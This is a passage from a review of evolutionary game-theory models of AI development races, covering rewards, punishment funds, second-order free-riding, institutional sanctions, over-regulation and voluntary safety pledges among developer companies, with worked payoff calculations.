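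In models of ordinary cooperation, too, rewarders lose out to those who cooperate but don't reward. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2015) compared 24 systems of reward and punishment, some of which also rewarded or punished people for how they treated others. Systems that rewarded cooperators but gave nobody a reason to hand out the rewards never reached lasting cooperation. In the race, random switches keep restarting the cycle, so rewarders can continue to be useful even though they never last.

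Developers that reward safe rivals could get something in return if they were known for doing so. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (Pal and Hilbe, 2022) models pairs in which one person decides whether to help and the other then decides whether to reward. The helper sometimes knows the other's habits beforehand and can help only those who reward help. Rewarding and helping spread together once the chance of knowing exceeds the cost of a reward divided by the benefit of being helped. If a reward costs 1 and help is worth 4, that chance has to be above a quarter. The race model has no equivalent strategy, such as playing SAFE only against known rewarders, so it probably understates what reward could do where developers know each other's record.

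### Reward compared with punishment

Han and colleagues compared the two incentives across a range of values for s_α and s_β. In the dilemma zone, at p_r = 0.75, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as reward for almost all of these values. When s_α and s_β are both 1, they report that a population with rewarders is unsafe 90 per cent of the time, far more often than a population with punishers.

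With no net gain, rewarders are no better than always-safe developers at displacing AU. They lower AU's share slightly, from about 96 per cent, only because random switches produce two kinds of safe developer instead of one.

The exception is reward that is costly but highly efficient. With speeds of 1.5 and 3, for example, Han and colleagues find less unsafe development with reward than with punishment. The fixation formula gives unsafe shares of about 20 per cent with reward and 31 per cent with punishment.

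This is partly because punishment is weakest there. A punisher that gives up 1.5 of speed stops moving, so it can't win the race however much it slows its rival. Taking 3 from a developer that moves at 1.5 also slows it no more than taking 1.5 would. Reward has no such limit in the model, since two rewarders keep getting faster as the net gain rises.

The ranking reverses when a developer can reward or punish a rival without slowing itself down. If the rival gains or loses 1.5 in speed, the net gain from reward is still 1.5 and the unsafe share stays at about 20 per cent. But a punisher now keeps its full speed while its rival stops, so it wins the prize, as in the earlier example where efficient punishment left almost no unsafe development.

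Stronger selection widens the gap in the case that favours reward. At β = 0.1, the long-run unsafe share is below 0.1 per cent with reward and about 96 per cent with punishment. But these shares are a poor guide to any realistic period, because at this β a lone rewarder has only about a 1 in 290 million chance of taking over an unsafe population.

Han and colleagues also put all four strategies in one population. Punishers play SAFE, so rewarders speed them up, but punishers don't speed rewarders up in return. Punishers therefore displace rewarders, just as always-safe developers do. The share of unsafe development was much the same as with punishment alone, and they conclude that punishment is more likely than reward to prevail when developers organise incentives themselves.

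Rewarders may still help reduce unsafe development where they are efficient. In the case with speeds of 1.5 and 3, the fixation formula gives an unsafe share of about 9 per cent when both rewarding and punishing are available, which is lower than with either alone. The population leaves the unsafe state mainly through rewarders, who establish themselves there more easily than punishers do. It then consists of punishers about half the time, because unsafe newcomers almost never displace them. The population consists of rewarders less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so their contribution can't be seen by counting them.

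### Reward when the risk is low

Han and colleagues find that efficient punishment can cause over-regulation in the innovation zone, but reward does not. At p_r = 0.25, unsafe development remains dominant for all values of s_α and s_β they tried.

The cycle explains why. If the net gain is 3, RS is risk-dominant over AU even at this low risk, but a lone rewarder has only about 4 chances in 10 million of taking over an unsafe population at β = 0.01. If rewarders did take over, always-safe developers would soon displace them, and a lone unsafe newcomer would then have a 47 per cent chance of displacing the always-safe developers. Always-safe developers do not displace punishers as easily, because punishers have no one to punish in a safe population and so lose nothing.

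On this basis, Han and colleagues suggest that reward is the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is. Where the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products, they think strong sanctions may work better. The drawback of this advice depends on how efficient rewards are. A reward with no net gain does no harm in the innovation zone, but at p_r = 0.75, where safety would be better for everyone, it leaves the population unsafe 90 per cent of the time.

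Mutual reward also raises a difficulty about what counts as harm, because it creates speed from nothing. In the case with speeds of 1.5 and 3, two rewarders move at 2.5 while still taking every precaution, faster than two unsafe developers at 1.5. Safety and speed then no longer conflict, though the dilemma arose from that conflict.

In the short-race approximation, a population of rewarders earns more than a population of unsafe developers when

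p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/s.

With s = 1.5, a net gain of 0.5 brings this threshold down to zero. The payoffs per round at p_r = 0.25 show the difference:

| Everyone plays | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| AS | 51 |
| AU | 57.8 |
| RS, net gain 0.5 | 76 |
| RS, net gain 1.5 | 126 |

In 2019, before the model had any rewards, Han and colleagues drew the zones by comparing only all-safe with all-unsafe populations. They found that average payoffs were highest in the innovation zone. The 2021 paper keeps those boundaries. If the comparison included populations of rewarders, a net gain of about 0.5 would remove the innovation zone almost entirely. With a net gain of 1.5, a population that stayed unsafe at p_r = 0.25 would be missing an outcome worth more than twice as much. Reward avoids over-regulation as Han and colleagues define it, but here that means it fails to move developers to the state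 in which they would earn most.

How seriously to take this depends on whether rivals can increase their combined speed by helping each other. Sharing knowledge might do it, since a firm can spend an afternoon telling a competitor about a failed experiment and save it months of work. Two equally busy firms that lend each other staff would probably gain nothing. A boost that takes a safe developer from speed 1 to speed 4, as in Han and colleagues' example, looks very large.

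Profitable exchange can also sustain behaviour that has little value of its own. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020), groups of four could contribute to a common project that returned only 0.8 points in total for every point contributed. In some groups, members could also give up 4 points to reward another member with 12. These groups contributed more than groups without rewards or punishments (7.2 points per person in each period, compared with 3.9), yet earned higher payoffs (40.6 compared with 29.2). They would have earned even more by rewarding each other and contributing nothing.

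The same could happen among unsafe developers, who have as much to gain from trading speed as safe ones do. The race model rules this out by letting only safe developers give rewards, and only for safe moves. Pal and Hilbe criticise earlier models of cooperation for a similar restriction. In their own model, rewards for uncooperative behaviour are possible but mostly stay rare when people can learn whom others reward. If unsafe developers in the race could exchange help with the same net gain, they would move at s + s_β − s_α, and a population of rewarders would earn more than they did only when

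p_r > (s − 1)/(s + s_β − s_α).

For s = 1.5 and a net gain of 1.5, the threshold is about 0.17. An innovation zone would exist again, but it would be only about half as wide as the original.

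## Who bears the cost of enforcement

Punishers and rewarders give up speed to make other developers safer. Always-safe developers benefit from the safer population without giving up any further speed to enforce safety. Researchers who study cooperation call this second-order free-riding, because these developers contribute to the common effort, unlike ordinary free-riders, but leave enforcement to others.

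Researchers first met the problem in public goods games. In the version that Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, use, each of five group members can contribute 1, and the game triples every contribution and divides it among the other four. A punisher contributes and then pays 0.7 to take 0.7 from each member who did not. A group with three punishers, one contributor who never punishes and one non-contributor ends up like this:

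| Member | Received from others | Contribution | Cost of punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 2.25 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.55 |
| Contributor who never punishes | 2.25 | −1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Non-contributor | 3 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.9 |

The fines leave the non-contributor worse off than if they had contributed, but the punishers earn the least of anyone. If people copy higher earners, contributors who never punish replace the punishers, and then contributing nothing pays best again. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishing as itself a public good that other cooperators can exploit.

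### Free-riding on rewards and punishments in the race

This problem is worse for rewarders. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, an always-safe developer earns 401 a round against a rewarder, while two rewarders earn 126 each. The contributor in the table gained only the 0.7 it saved by not punishing. The always-safe developer gains much more because the rewarder's help lets it win the race and take a prize that two rewarders would have split.

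The problem would remain even if a rewarder could raise its rival's speed by 1.5 without slowing down. Two rewarders would again earn 126 each, but an always-safe developer would earn 251 against a rewarder, and the rewarder would earn 1. Rewarding a safe rival lowers the rewarder's payoff mainly because the rival then wins the race.

Punishers are better off, since in a safe population they earn as much as always-safe developers. Han and colleagues therefore model the step between the two strategies as neutral drift, in which the numbers of each rise and fall by chance. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) describes the same drift in public goods games. Once no offenders remain, nobody can tell who would punish, so a population can lose most of its punishers without anyone noticing.

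In the race, drift can cause very large damage. With p_r = 0.6, β = 0.01 and punishment that stops both developers, a lone unsafe developer earns 61 a round against each always-safe rival and nothing against each punisher. It earns less than the safe developers around it as long as at least about 17 of the other 99 developers are punishers, but drift can reduce the number of punishers below that.

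Under the fixation formula, an always-safe newcomer has a 1 in 100 chance of replacing a population of punishers, and an unsafe newcomer then has about an 11 in 100 chance of replacing the always-safe developers. A lone punisher has only about an 8 in 100,000 chance of replacing an unsafe population. With only punishers and unsafe developers, the population would be unsafe less than 0.01 per cent of the time, but adding always-safe developers raises that to about 99 per cent.

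Punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe developers in both cases because risk dominance compares only two strategies at a time. It doesn't account for the damage done by a third strategy that never plays UNSAFE and, in a safe population, never earns more than a punisher.

The outcome is quite different when punishment lets the punisher win. With speed losses of 0.3 for the punisher and 1 for its rival, a punisher earns 71.5 a round against an unsafe developer, while an always-safe developer earns 0.6. Punishers therefore gain on both of the other strategies whenever unsafe developers appear. Drift still removes punishers while everyone is safe, but they return easily, and the same calculation gives an unsafe share of about 2 per cent. Sasaki and colleagues remark that cooperation may last better if a few free-riders survive, which fits this case well. Where punishing is a net loss, a few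 surviving unsafe developers would instead reduce the number of punishers, because each encounter leaves a punisher with −1 a round and an always-safe developer with 0.6.

### What a third developer would change

The classic free-rider problem is hard to see in a race between two developers, because when a punisher slows an unsafe rival, no other safe developer is in the race to benefit. Always-safe developers gain from punishers only indirectly, because punishers reduce the number of unsafe developers in the population.

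Consider a race with two safe developers and one unsafe one, in which punishing again costs the punisher 0.3 of speed and the unsafe developer 1. If one safe developer punishes, it moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5. The other safe developer still moves at 1 and wins. Extending the payoff rules to three developers gives each safe developer these earnings per round:

| Own choice | Other safe developer punishes | Other safe developer does not |
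|---|---|---|
| Punish | 36 | 0.3 |
| Do not punish | 101 | 0.1 |

Punishing the unsafe developer earns a safe one 71.5 a round in a two-way race. When a second safe developer joins the race, punishing earns only 0.3, and the safe developer that didn't punish wins the prize. Each safe developer would therefore much rather the other did the punishing. If neither does, the unsafe developer wins, but a safe developer that punishes alone gains almost nothing. Punishment that leaves the punisher better off looked like the best answer to free-riding, but it may depend on there being only two competitors.

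This is only an illustration. No published version of the race with three or more developers appears to include punishers or rewarders. Han and colleagues analysed larger races in 2019, but without enforcement. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models play races of up to five developers, but choose only between SAFE and UNSAFE. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* both model two developers, the latter to keep the model easy to follow. How punishment works in races with many developers is an open question, and it is important because larger races also need more enforcement.

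### Paying for punishment in advance

Researchers developed the main remedies in public goods games. Nobody seems to have added them to the race model, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

One remedy is a punishment fund that members pay into before anyone decides whether to contribute to the common effort, much as taxpayers pay for a police force before any crime happens. Advance payment shows who supports enforcement even when nobody offends, so the fund can also fine people who contribute to the common effort but don't pay for punishment. Direct punishers can't identify these people when there are no offenders.

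In Sigmund and colleagues' model, each payer puts 0.7 into the fund, which then fines each offender 0.7 for every payer in the group. People may also stay out of the game and earn a fixed 1. The long-run results for a population of 100, if people always copy higher earners and rarely experiment, are:

| Punishment available | Are second-order free-riders fined? | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | no | fund payers 14%; contributors, non-contributors and abstainers 29% each |
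| Fund | yes | everyone pays into the fund |
| Direct | yes or no | direct punishers 94% |
| Both | no | direct punishers 95% |
| Both | yes | everyone pays into the fund |

The fund does badly if second-order free-riders are not fined, and takes over completely if they are. When everyone contributes and nobody offends, direct punishers earn 2 each, but fund payers earn only 1.3 because they pay even when there is nobody to punish. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

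Both kinds of punishment emerge in this model only if people can stay out. If participation is compulsory, the population ends up with only non-contributors. When people can abstain, abstainers replace non-contributors because they earn more, and contributors can then spread again. Each cycle gives punishers another chance to become established. Developers in the race model always compete, and a company that expects the winner to dominate its field might not see staying out as an option either.

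Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model's predictions with real money. In eight groups of five, participants could contribute 50 cents to a common pot, pay 50 cents into a punishment fund called "police", and punish others directly. After 10 of the 25 rounds, people who contributed without paying for punishment faced the same fines as non-contributors. In the last 10 rounds, a majority of the group paid into the fund 87.5 per cent of the time, and direct punishment almost disappeared. Average earnings fell substantially, and in separate groups that had only the fund, they fell by about a third.

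Before the extra fines began, participants used the fund slightly more than direct punishment, although the model predicts that direct punishers would win under those conditions. The experiment's costs were also chosen to match the theory, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how wasteful a well-designed fund would be.

The fine for not supporting the fund has to outweigh what a player saves by not paying into it. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated players on a grid who interacted only with their neighbours. Supporters paid 1 into the fund. Players who contributed to the public good but not to the fund were fined half as much as players who contributed to neither. These second-order free-riders wiped out the fund's supporters when the full fine was 1.99, but the supporters wiped them out when it was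 2.01. The outcome switches at 2 because half the fine then equals the payment, so avoiding the payment no longer saves anything.

Perc also tracked the fund's budget. The fund stayed solvent only where second-order free-riders had died out, but it could do so with up to half the population contributing nothing. Second-order free-riders replaced the supporters who paid for the fund, while non-contributors did not.

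A rough calculation suggests that similar fines could greatly reduce unsafe development in the race. In the earlier example at p_r = 0.6, drift left the population unsafe 99 per cent of the time. If every always-safe developer had to pay a fine of 10 a round, its chance of replacing a population of punishers would drop from 1 in 100 to about 5 in a million, and the population would be unsafe about 4 per cent of the time. This assumes that somebody can identify the developers that would never punish and collect the fine at no cost to the punishers. An advance payment would identify those developers, but it would also reduce what punishers earn.

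In the race literature, the closest equivalent to paying into a punishment fund is the pledge in *Voluntary safety commitments*. Two developers can promise each other to act safely, and whoever breaks the promise is punished. Like a payment into the fund, a pledge shows a developer's intentions in advance, but it does not show whether the developer would bear the cost of punishing anyone.

### Getting a fund started

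Fines on second-order free-riders protect an existing punishment fund, but they do little to help the first few people who pay into one. In a large population, those few would have to punish nearly everybody. A lone punisher in a population of unsafe AI developers faces much the same problem.

Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, find that a reward fund can help. People donate to it, an outside source adds to their donations, and the fund shares the total among those who contribute to the common effort. Those who also pay for punishment receive a larger share. In the model this happens in stages:

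1. Donors to the reward fund spread among the non-contributors, because they receive part of the enlarged fund themselves.
2. Supporters of punishment become more common, because the reward fund pays them a bonus.
3. The punishment fund grows and fines everyone who doesn't support it.
4. Supporters of punishment take over and the reward fund disappears.

Supporters of punishment never spread from small numbers in these very large populations without the reward fund, even if people can stay out of the game. The fund makes it possible for them to spread even when participation is compulsory, which would suit the race because nobody can stay out of it. The fines on second-order free-riders are still essential because without them ordinary contributors displace the fund's supporters.

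When both rewarders and punishers are available in the race, they already follow part of this sequence. Rewarders break up an unsafe population, and punishers replace the rewarders. But always-safe developers also replace rewarders, and nobody fines them for leaving punishment to others. Sasaki and colleagues' remedy also shifts some of the cost to the outside source that pays to make the rewards attractive. For AI developers, that source would probably be a government or a wealthy foundation.

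A fund may also attract support by being visible. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, treat investment in punishment as an advance signal to potential offenders. In their model, this signal can be crucial for a fund to evolve. They too find that, without the signal, a fund needs both the option to stay out and fines on second-order free-riders.

### When punishment falls on the well-behaved

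All these remedies assume that punishment falls on offenders. However, *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites public goods experiments with sixteen groups of participants from different societies, in which people commonly punished those who had contributed. In some societies, this "antisocial punishment" cancelled out the benefit of punishment for cooperation. It was harsher where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker. Evolutionary models can also lose the benefit when they allow every kind of punishment instead of only punishment of offenders.

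Han and colleagues exclude antisocial punishment by assumption. The assumption matters most where punishment looks most attractive, because a punishment that slows its target much more than the punisher could also be profitable to use against safe rivals. Suppose a safe developer could give up 0.3 of its own speed to cut a safe rival's speed by 1. From the second round, the rival would stop and the attacker would continue at 0.7. The attacker would win the whole prize and earn about 73 a round, compared with 51 if neither attacked. Others would copy it, and two such attackers would stop each other and earn −1 each. The attack wouldn't be profitable if both sides lost the same speed.

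In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) offer a partial answer by pointing out that antisocial punishers also have free-riders. On a grid where contributions triple in groups of five, contributors who punish offenders always lose to non-contributors who punish contributors, if those are the only two strategies. The result can change when some non-contributors punish nobody. They avoid the cost of antisocial punishment and form a thin layer around clusters of punishing contributors, which keeps the antisocial punishers away. The clusters can then grow until they fill the grid.

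This protection depends on players having fixed neighbours. When anyone can meet anyone, contributors in this game die out unless the return on contributions exceeds the size of the group. The standard race model also lets any developer meet any other, so it lacks this protection. Even on the grid, antisocial punishment does harm when punishers lose little compared with the damage they inflict, which is also when sabotage is advantageous in the race.

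A central fund could address the problem by taking over all punishment, so that no developer decides for itself whom to slow down. But developers would then have a reason to corrupt the fund. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds people who bribe the fund to escape its fines to Sigmund and colleagues' model. When the fines are severe, only about 35 per cent of the population supports the fund in the long run. Bribers make up 19 per cent, and most of the rest stay out or contribute nothing. Milder fines work better because the fund no longer drives out people who punish offenders directly, who then make up about 93 per cent of the population.

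Severe fines become workable again when people can both pay into the fund and punish offenders themselves, without the fund fining them for it. About 96 per cent of the population ends up doing both, even though this costs more than supporting the fund alone. The equivalent for AI developers would be to help pay for a common enforcement body and still report an unsafe rival when that body fails to act.

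## Punishment by an institution and the risk of over-regulation

When a public body punishes unsafe developers, no developer has to give up speed to do it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* adds to the race model an institution that does not compete, such as the European Union or the United Nations. If a developer plays UNSAFE, the institution cuts its speed by s_β in the next round. An always-unsafe developer therefore moves at s − s_β from the second round on, while safe developers keep their speed of 1. Developers who punish others are no longer needed, so the population contains only always-safe and always-unsafe developers. The institution detects every unsafe move, and the model leaves out its running costs. The researchers don't specify how the institution slows a developer down, but suspending a licence or requiring a review before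 the next stage of development might do so.

An effective institution also helps a lone safe developer avoid the difficulty that lone punishers had in spreading. If the institution cuts an unsafe developer's speed by 1, from s = 1.5 to 0.5, that developer loses to any safe rival. At a risk of p_r = 0.6, a lone safe developer in an unsafe population earns about 102 a round, because it wins the whole prize in every race, while the unsafe developers earn about 11. At β = 0.01, the fixation formula gives it a 60 per cent chance of taking over. At the same risk, a lone punisher whose punishment stopped both sides had a chance of about 8 in 100,000.

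### What a fixed cut in speed achieves

The researchers calculated how common unsafe development would be under cuts of 1 and 0.5, for a range of speeds and disaster risks, at β = 1. The larger cut reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but also in the innovation zone. The smaller cut causes less over-regulation, but it also reduces unsafe development less in the dilemma zone.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where this trade-off comes from. Suppose the punished speed, s − s_β, is still above 1. The unsafe developer then beats a safe rival as before, only more slowly. The condition for safety to be risk-dominant is the one for an unpunished race, with the lower speed in place of s:

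p_r > 1 − 1/(3(s − s_β)).

If the punished speed falls below 1, the safe developer wins. Leaving out market income, it earns B/W against an unsafe rival and B/(2W) against a safe one. The unsafe developer earns nothing against a safe rival and at most (s − s_β)B/(2W) against another unsafe one. Safety is then risk-dominant at any disaster risk, including zero. (At a punished speed of exactly 1, the unsafe developer keeps the lead it gained in the unpunished first round, so it still wins.)

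| Speed s | Safety is better for the group when p_r exceeds | Safety is risk-dominant when p_r exceeds: no cut | Cut of 0.5 | Cut of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Ideally, safety would prevail exactly where it is better for the group, and the last two columns would match the second. This requires a punished speed of s/3. When s is below 3, that speed is below 1 and the unsafe developer loses every race against a safe one, so no fixed cut can produce the right threshold. As the cut grows, the threshold falls gradually to about 0.67 and then drops to zero. At s = 1.5, where the right threshold is 0.33, the regulator can choose only between too little safety and safety at every level of risk. A match is possible when s is above 3. At s = 4, for example, a cut of 2.67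 leaves a speed of 1.33 and gives the correct threshold of 0.75.

A speed cut that is too small also does harm. If the institution slows unsafe developers by 0.4, from s = 1.5 to 1.1, the threshold falls only to 0.70, so at p_r = 0.6 the population stays unsafe. Its members then earn about 23 a round, compared with 31 without the punishment. Charts of how often developers play UNSAFE don't show this loss, because their behavior hasn't changed.

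### Fines and cuts in speed

Regulators fine companies more often than they slow them down. In the 2019 game by Han and colleagues, the closest thing to a fine is that an unsafe developer loses a round's income when caught.

Catching unsafe developers changes very little in a short race, because the whole market is worth only 4 a round. Even if the institution caught every unsafe developer in every round, an always-unsafe developer would still earn (1 − p_r) × 150 a round against a safe rival, compared with (1 − p_r) × 152.4 without monitoring. The threshold for safety to be risk-dominant would fall only from 0.775 to 0.76. Han and colleagues also tried longer penalties, in which a caught developer loses its income for many rounds. The results for short races stayed the same, because the penalty doesn't affect who wins.

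A large enough fine would work. At p_r = 0.6, an unsafe developer would have to pay about 20 a round before safety became risk-dominant, which is five times the income of the whole market. If the fine were B/(2W), or 50 a round here, safety would be risk-dominant when

B/(2W) + B/W > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. That is exactly the threshold at which safety becomes better for the group, whatever the value of s. The reason is that a safe developer loses half a prize when its rival is unsafe instead of safe, and the fine charges the unsafe rival that amount. Economists call this a corrective tax. Han and colleagues did not model fines of this size, which would be hard to collect. The developer has to pay even if a disaster has wiped out everything it earned, and the regulator has to know how much the prize is worth.

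An institution might also withhold the prize. *Voluntary safety commitments* notes that a vaccine developer earns nothing until the authorities approve its vaccine, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system at once. If an authority refused approval to unsafe winners about 44 per cent of the time, safety would become risk-dominant at p_r = 0.6. Refusing approval works like a higher disaster risk, because the winner loses everything in either case.

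*Trust or Check?* (2026) models punishment as a lower payoff for developers that release unsafe systems, in a repeated game with users who decide whether to trust them. The size of the penalty matters in this model too, and unsafe strategies persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak.

Losing round income is a serious penalty in a long race. Han and colleagues examined a million-step race in which the prize adds only 0.01 per round. Without detection, always-safe developers are risk-dominant over unsafe ones only when the disaster risk, p_r, exceeds 0.64. If unsafe developers are caught half the time, always-safe developers are risk-dominant at any value of p_r.

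Such monitoring can easily be excessive. When the disaster risk is low (p_r = 0.1) and there is no detection, unsafe developers prevail and earn 1.8 a round. When half of unsafe rounds are detected, safe developers prevail and earn 1, whereas an entirely unsafe population would earn 1.35 even after its losses from detection. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring in long races when the disaster risk is low. They found that high levels of monitoring align individual and group interests but lower average payoffs. When the disaster risk is high, an intermediate level of monitoring gives the best average payoff.

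Han and colleagues note that the 2019 game leaves out the possibility that detected misconduct might lengthen the race, for instance by damaging public trust in the technology. Getting caught would then slow a developer down as well as fine it, and detection could matter in short races too.

### Over-regulation in numbers

Over-regulation is easiest to see with the efficient punisher, which gives up 0.3 of its own speed to reduce an unsafe rival's speed by 1. At p_r = 0.1 and s = 1.5, the race is well inside the innovation zone. A population of unsafe developers earns (1 − 0.1) × 77, or about 69 per round, while a population of safe developers earns 51.

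| | Against PS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| PS earns | 51 | 71.5 |
| AU earns | 1.7 | 69.3 |

A lone punisher in the unsafe population earns 71.5, slightly more than its neighbours. It finishes later but doesn't share the prize. Other developers copy the punisher and earn more by doing so, but each new punisher makes unsafe development less profitable. Once everyone punishes, nobody is left to beat, and each developer earns only 51, about a quarter less than when all were unsafe. An unsafe newcomer earns 1.7 and has practically no chance of bringing back the more profitable state.

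Punishers are risk-dominant here even when unsafe development carries no risk (p_r = 0). Against one opponent of each kind, they earn 51 + 71.5 = 122.5, while unsafe developers earn 1.7 + 77 = 78.7. Han and colleagues attribute over-regulation to punishers that keep moving and end up faster than their punished rivals, which lets punishers win when disaster risk is low.

Always-safe developers undo a little of this by replacing punishers through drift. In a population with all three strategies, the fixation formula at β = 0.01 gives an unsafe share of about 12 per cent and an average income of about 53 a round. An institution's punishment doesn't fade this way. If it cuts unsafe speed by 1, it protects every safe developer equally, and unsafe development almost never returns. An institution can therefore enforce a mistaken policy more thoroughly than rivals can. Rewards avoid this problem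 because rewarders don't last in the population.

Payoffs fall from 69 to 51 only when counted per round. Over a whole race at p_r = 0.1, two unsafe developers earn about 4,620 each on average, less than the 5,100 each that two safe ones earn, so by this measure the punishers have made developers better off.

### Why sanctions are hard to target

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe development only outside the innovation zone. To do so, it would need to know both the disaster risk and how much time developers save by skipping precautions. A small mistake about either can lead it to choose the wrong policy. Suppose the disaster risk is known to be 0.3. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the race is in the innovation zone, and sanctions make the developers worse off. If it is only 1.2 times as fast, the dilemma zone covers disaster risks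 from 0.17 to 0.72, so sanctions are needed.

Information of this kind tends to arrive late, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict. By the time people use it widely and its effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. *Voluntary safety commitments* applies this to AI. A regulator might have to wait for audits or even widespread use to learn how risky a system is, and by then it could be too late to regulate.

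Whether an uncertain regulator should hold back depends on how likely it thinks each level of risk is. In the running example, developers earn 51 a round under effective sanctions, whatever the risk, while an unregulated unsafe population earns 77 × (1 − p_r). Suppose the regulator thinks p_r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Without sanctions, the developers earn 69.3 in one case and 30.8 in the other, an average of about 50, so punishing everyone is slightly better. If the regulator thought the lower risk was twice as likely as the higher one, the average without sanctions would be about 56, and it would do better to leave developers alone.

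With perfect information, the regulator would impose sanctions only at the higher risk, and the average in the first case would be about 60 instead of 51. Developers lose that difference because the regulator doesn't know the true risk. They would regain it under a policy that let them take risks at 0.1 but not at 0.6, even if the regulator didn't know which figure was true.

### Punishing only broken pledges

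*Voluntary safety commitments* proposes such a policy. Before a race begins, each developer can offer to pledge to play SAFE in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it, and a developer that then plays UNSAFE faces punishment. A developer that refuses to pledge can play UNSAFE without penalty.

With an institution to do the punishing, there are four strategies:

- AS-in offers to pledge and keeps its word. If the rival refuses, it plays UNSAFE.
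- AU-in offers to pledge and plays UNSAFE anyway.
- AS-out refuses to pledge but plays SAFE.
- AU-out refuses to pledge and plays UNSAFE.

If rivals do the punishing, players using a fifth strategy behave like AS-in players but also slow down anyone who breaks a pledge, which slows them down too. AS-in players are then second-order free-riders, because they benefit from the punishment without helping to carry it out.

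The scheme depends on what AS-in does when a rival refuses. The payoffs per round below come from applying the paper's rules to the running example, with s = 1.5 and a cut of 1, leaving out the cost of making a pledge.

| | Against AS-in | Against AU-in | Against AU-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in earns | 51 | 102 | (1 − p_r) × 77 |
| AU-in earns | 1.3 | (1 − p_r) × 27 | (1 − p_r) × 77 |
| AU-out earns | (1 − p_r) × 77 | (1 − p_r) × 77 | (1 − p_r) × 77 |

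An openly unsafe developer can no longer race against a safe one. Its rival sees its refusal before the race starts and plays UNSAFE from the first round, so the two split the prize. A developer that instead copies its rival's last move responds one round too late.

AS-in is risk-dominant over AU-out when

51 + (1 − p_r) × 77 > 2 × (1 − p_r) × 77,

and therefore when 51 > (1 − p_r) × 77. This is the condition for a safe population to earn more than an unsafe one. Each developer's choice now comes down to the same comparison as the group's, so pledges spread where safety is better for the developers and disappear where it is worse. The regulator doesn't need to know the disaster risk or the speed advantage. The developers do not need to calculate them either, as long as the risk shows up in what they earn.

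Pledging also starts easily. A lone AS-in developer among AU-out developers earns the same as they do, since they all refuse its offer to pledge and it then plays UNSAFE too. It gains as soon as it meets another developer willing to pledge. At p_r = 0.6 and β = 0.01, its chance of taking over is about 3.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage. At β = 1, the value used in the paper, the chance is about 26 per cent.

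The researchers compared behaviour with and without pledges at s = 1.5, with rivals doing the punishing:

| Range of risk | Punishing every unsafe developer | Punishing only broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | efficient punishment makes safety common in much of the zone | openly unsafe developers (AU-out) dominate |
| Lower part of the dilemma zone | unsafe development stays common if punishment is inefficient | developers that pledge and punish dominate |
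| Upper part of the dilemma zone and compliance zone | safety is common, though inefficient punishment leaves some unsafe development in the dilemma zone | developers that are safe without pledging (AS-out) dominate |

The same pattern held for weaker and stronger selection, at β = 0.1 and β = 10. When an institution did the punishing, pledges again made the dilemma zone much safer without reducing unsafe development in the innovation zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) draws the same contrast between punishing everyone and punishing only those who break a commitment.

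Punishment still has to be strong enough to stop cheats. If it cuts a cheat's speed by 0.5 instead of 1, a developer that breaks its pledge moves as fast as its rival from the second round and wins by half a step. A lone cheat among developers that keep their pledges then earns about 102 × (1 − p_r), which is more than the 51 the others earn whenever p_r is below 0.5. The smaller cut therefore doesn't deter cheating in the lower part of the dilemma zone, which fits the paper's finding that it gives weaker results there. Cheats also survive when rivals punish them inefficiently. The researchers suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could make punishment more effective.

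The researchers place their proposal between soft law and hard law. Soft law consists of voluntary standards, such as professional guidelines and codes of conduct, that governments cannot directly enforce. Under the proposal, developers choose whether to join, but those that join can't break the rules without consequences. The researchers think ordinary contracts could make these pledges binding. By contrast, they think the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to promise in advance to share very large AI profits with society, would need substantial new legal mechanisms. But they also expect that a worldwide race would need an international institution, and contracts between companies in rival countries may be no easier to enforce than a treaty.

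The pledge also relies on an uncomfortable threat, because a developer that wants to be safe has to be willing to skip precautions whenever a rival won't sign, even against AS-out, which would have been safe anyway. The paper reports similar safety outcomes in a version where developers willing to pledge play SAFE even without an agreement. If all of these developers do so, that result is surprising given the payoffs above, because an openly unsafe developer would win the whole prize from each of them, as AU does from AS.

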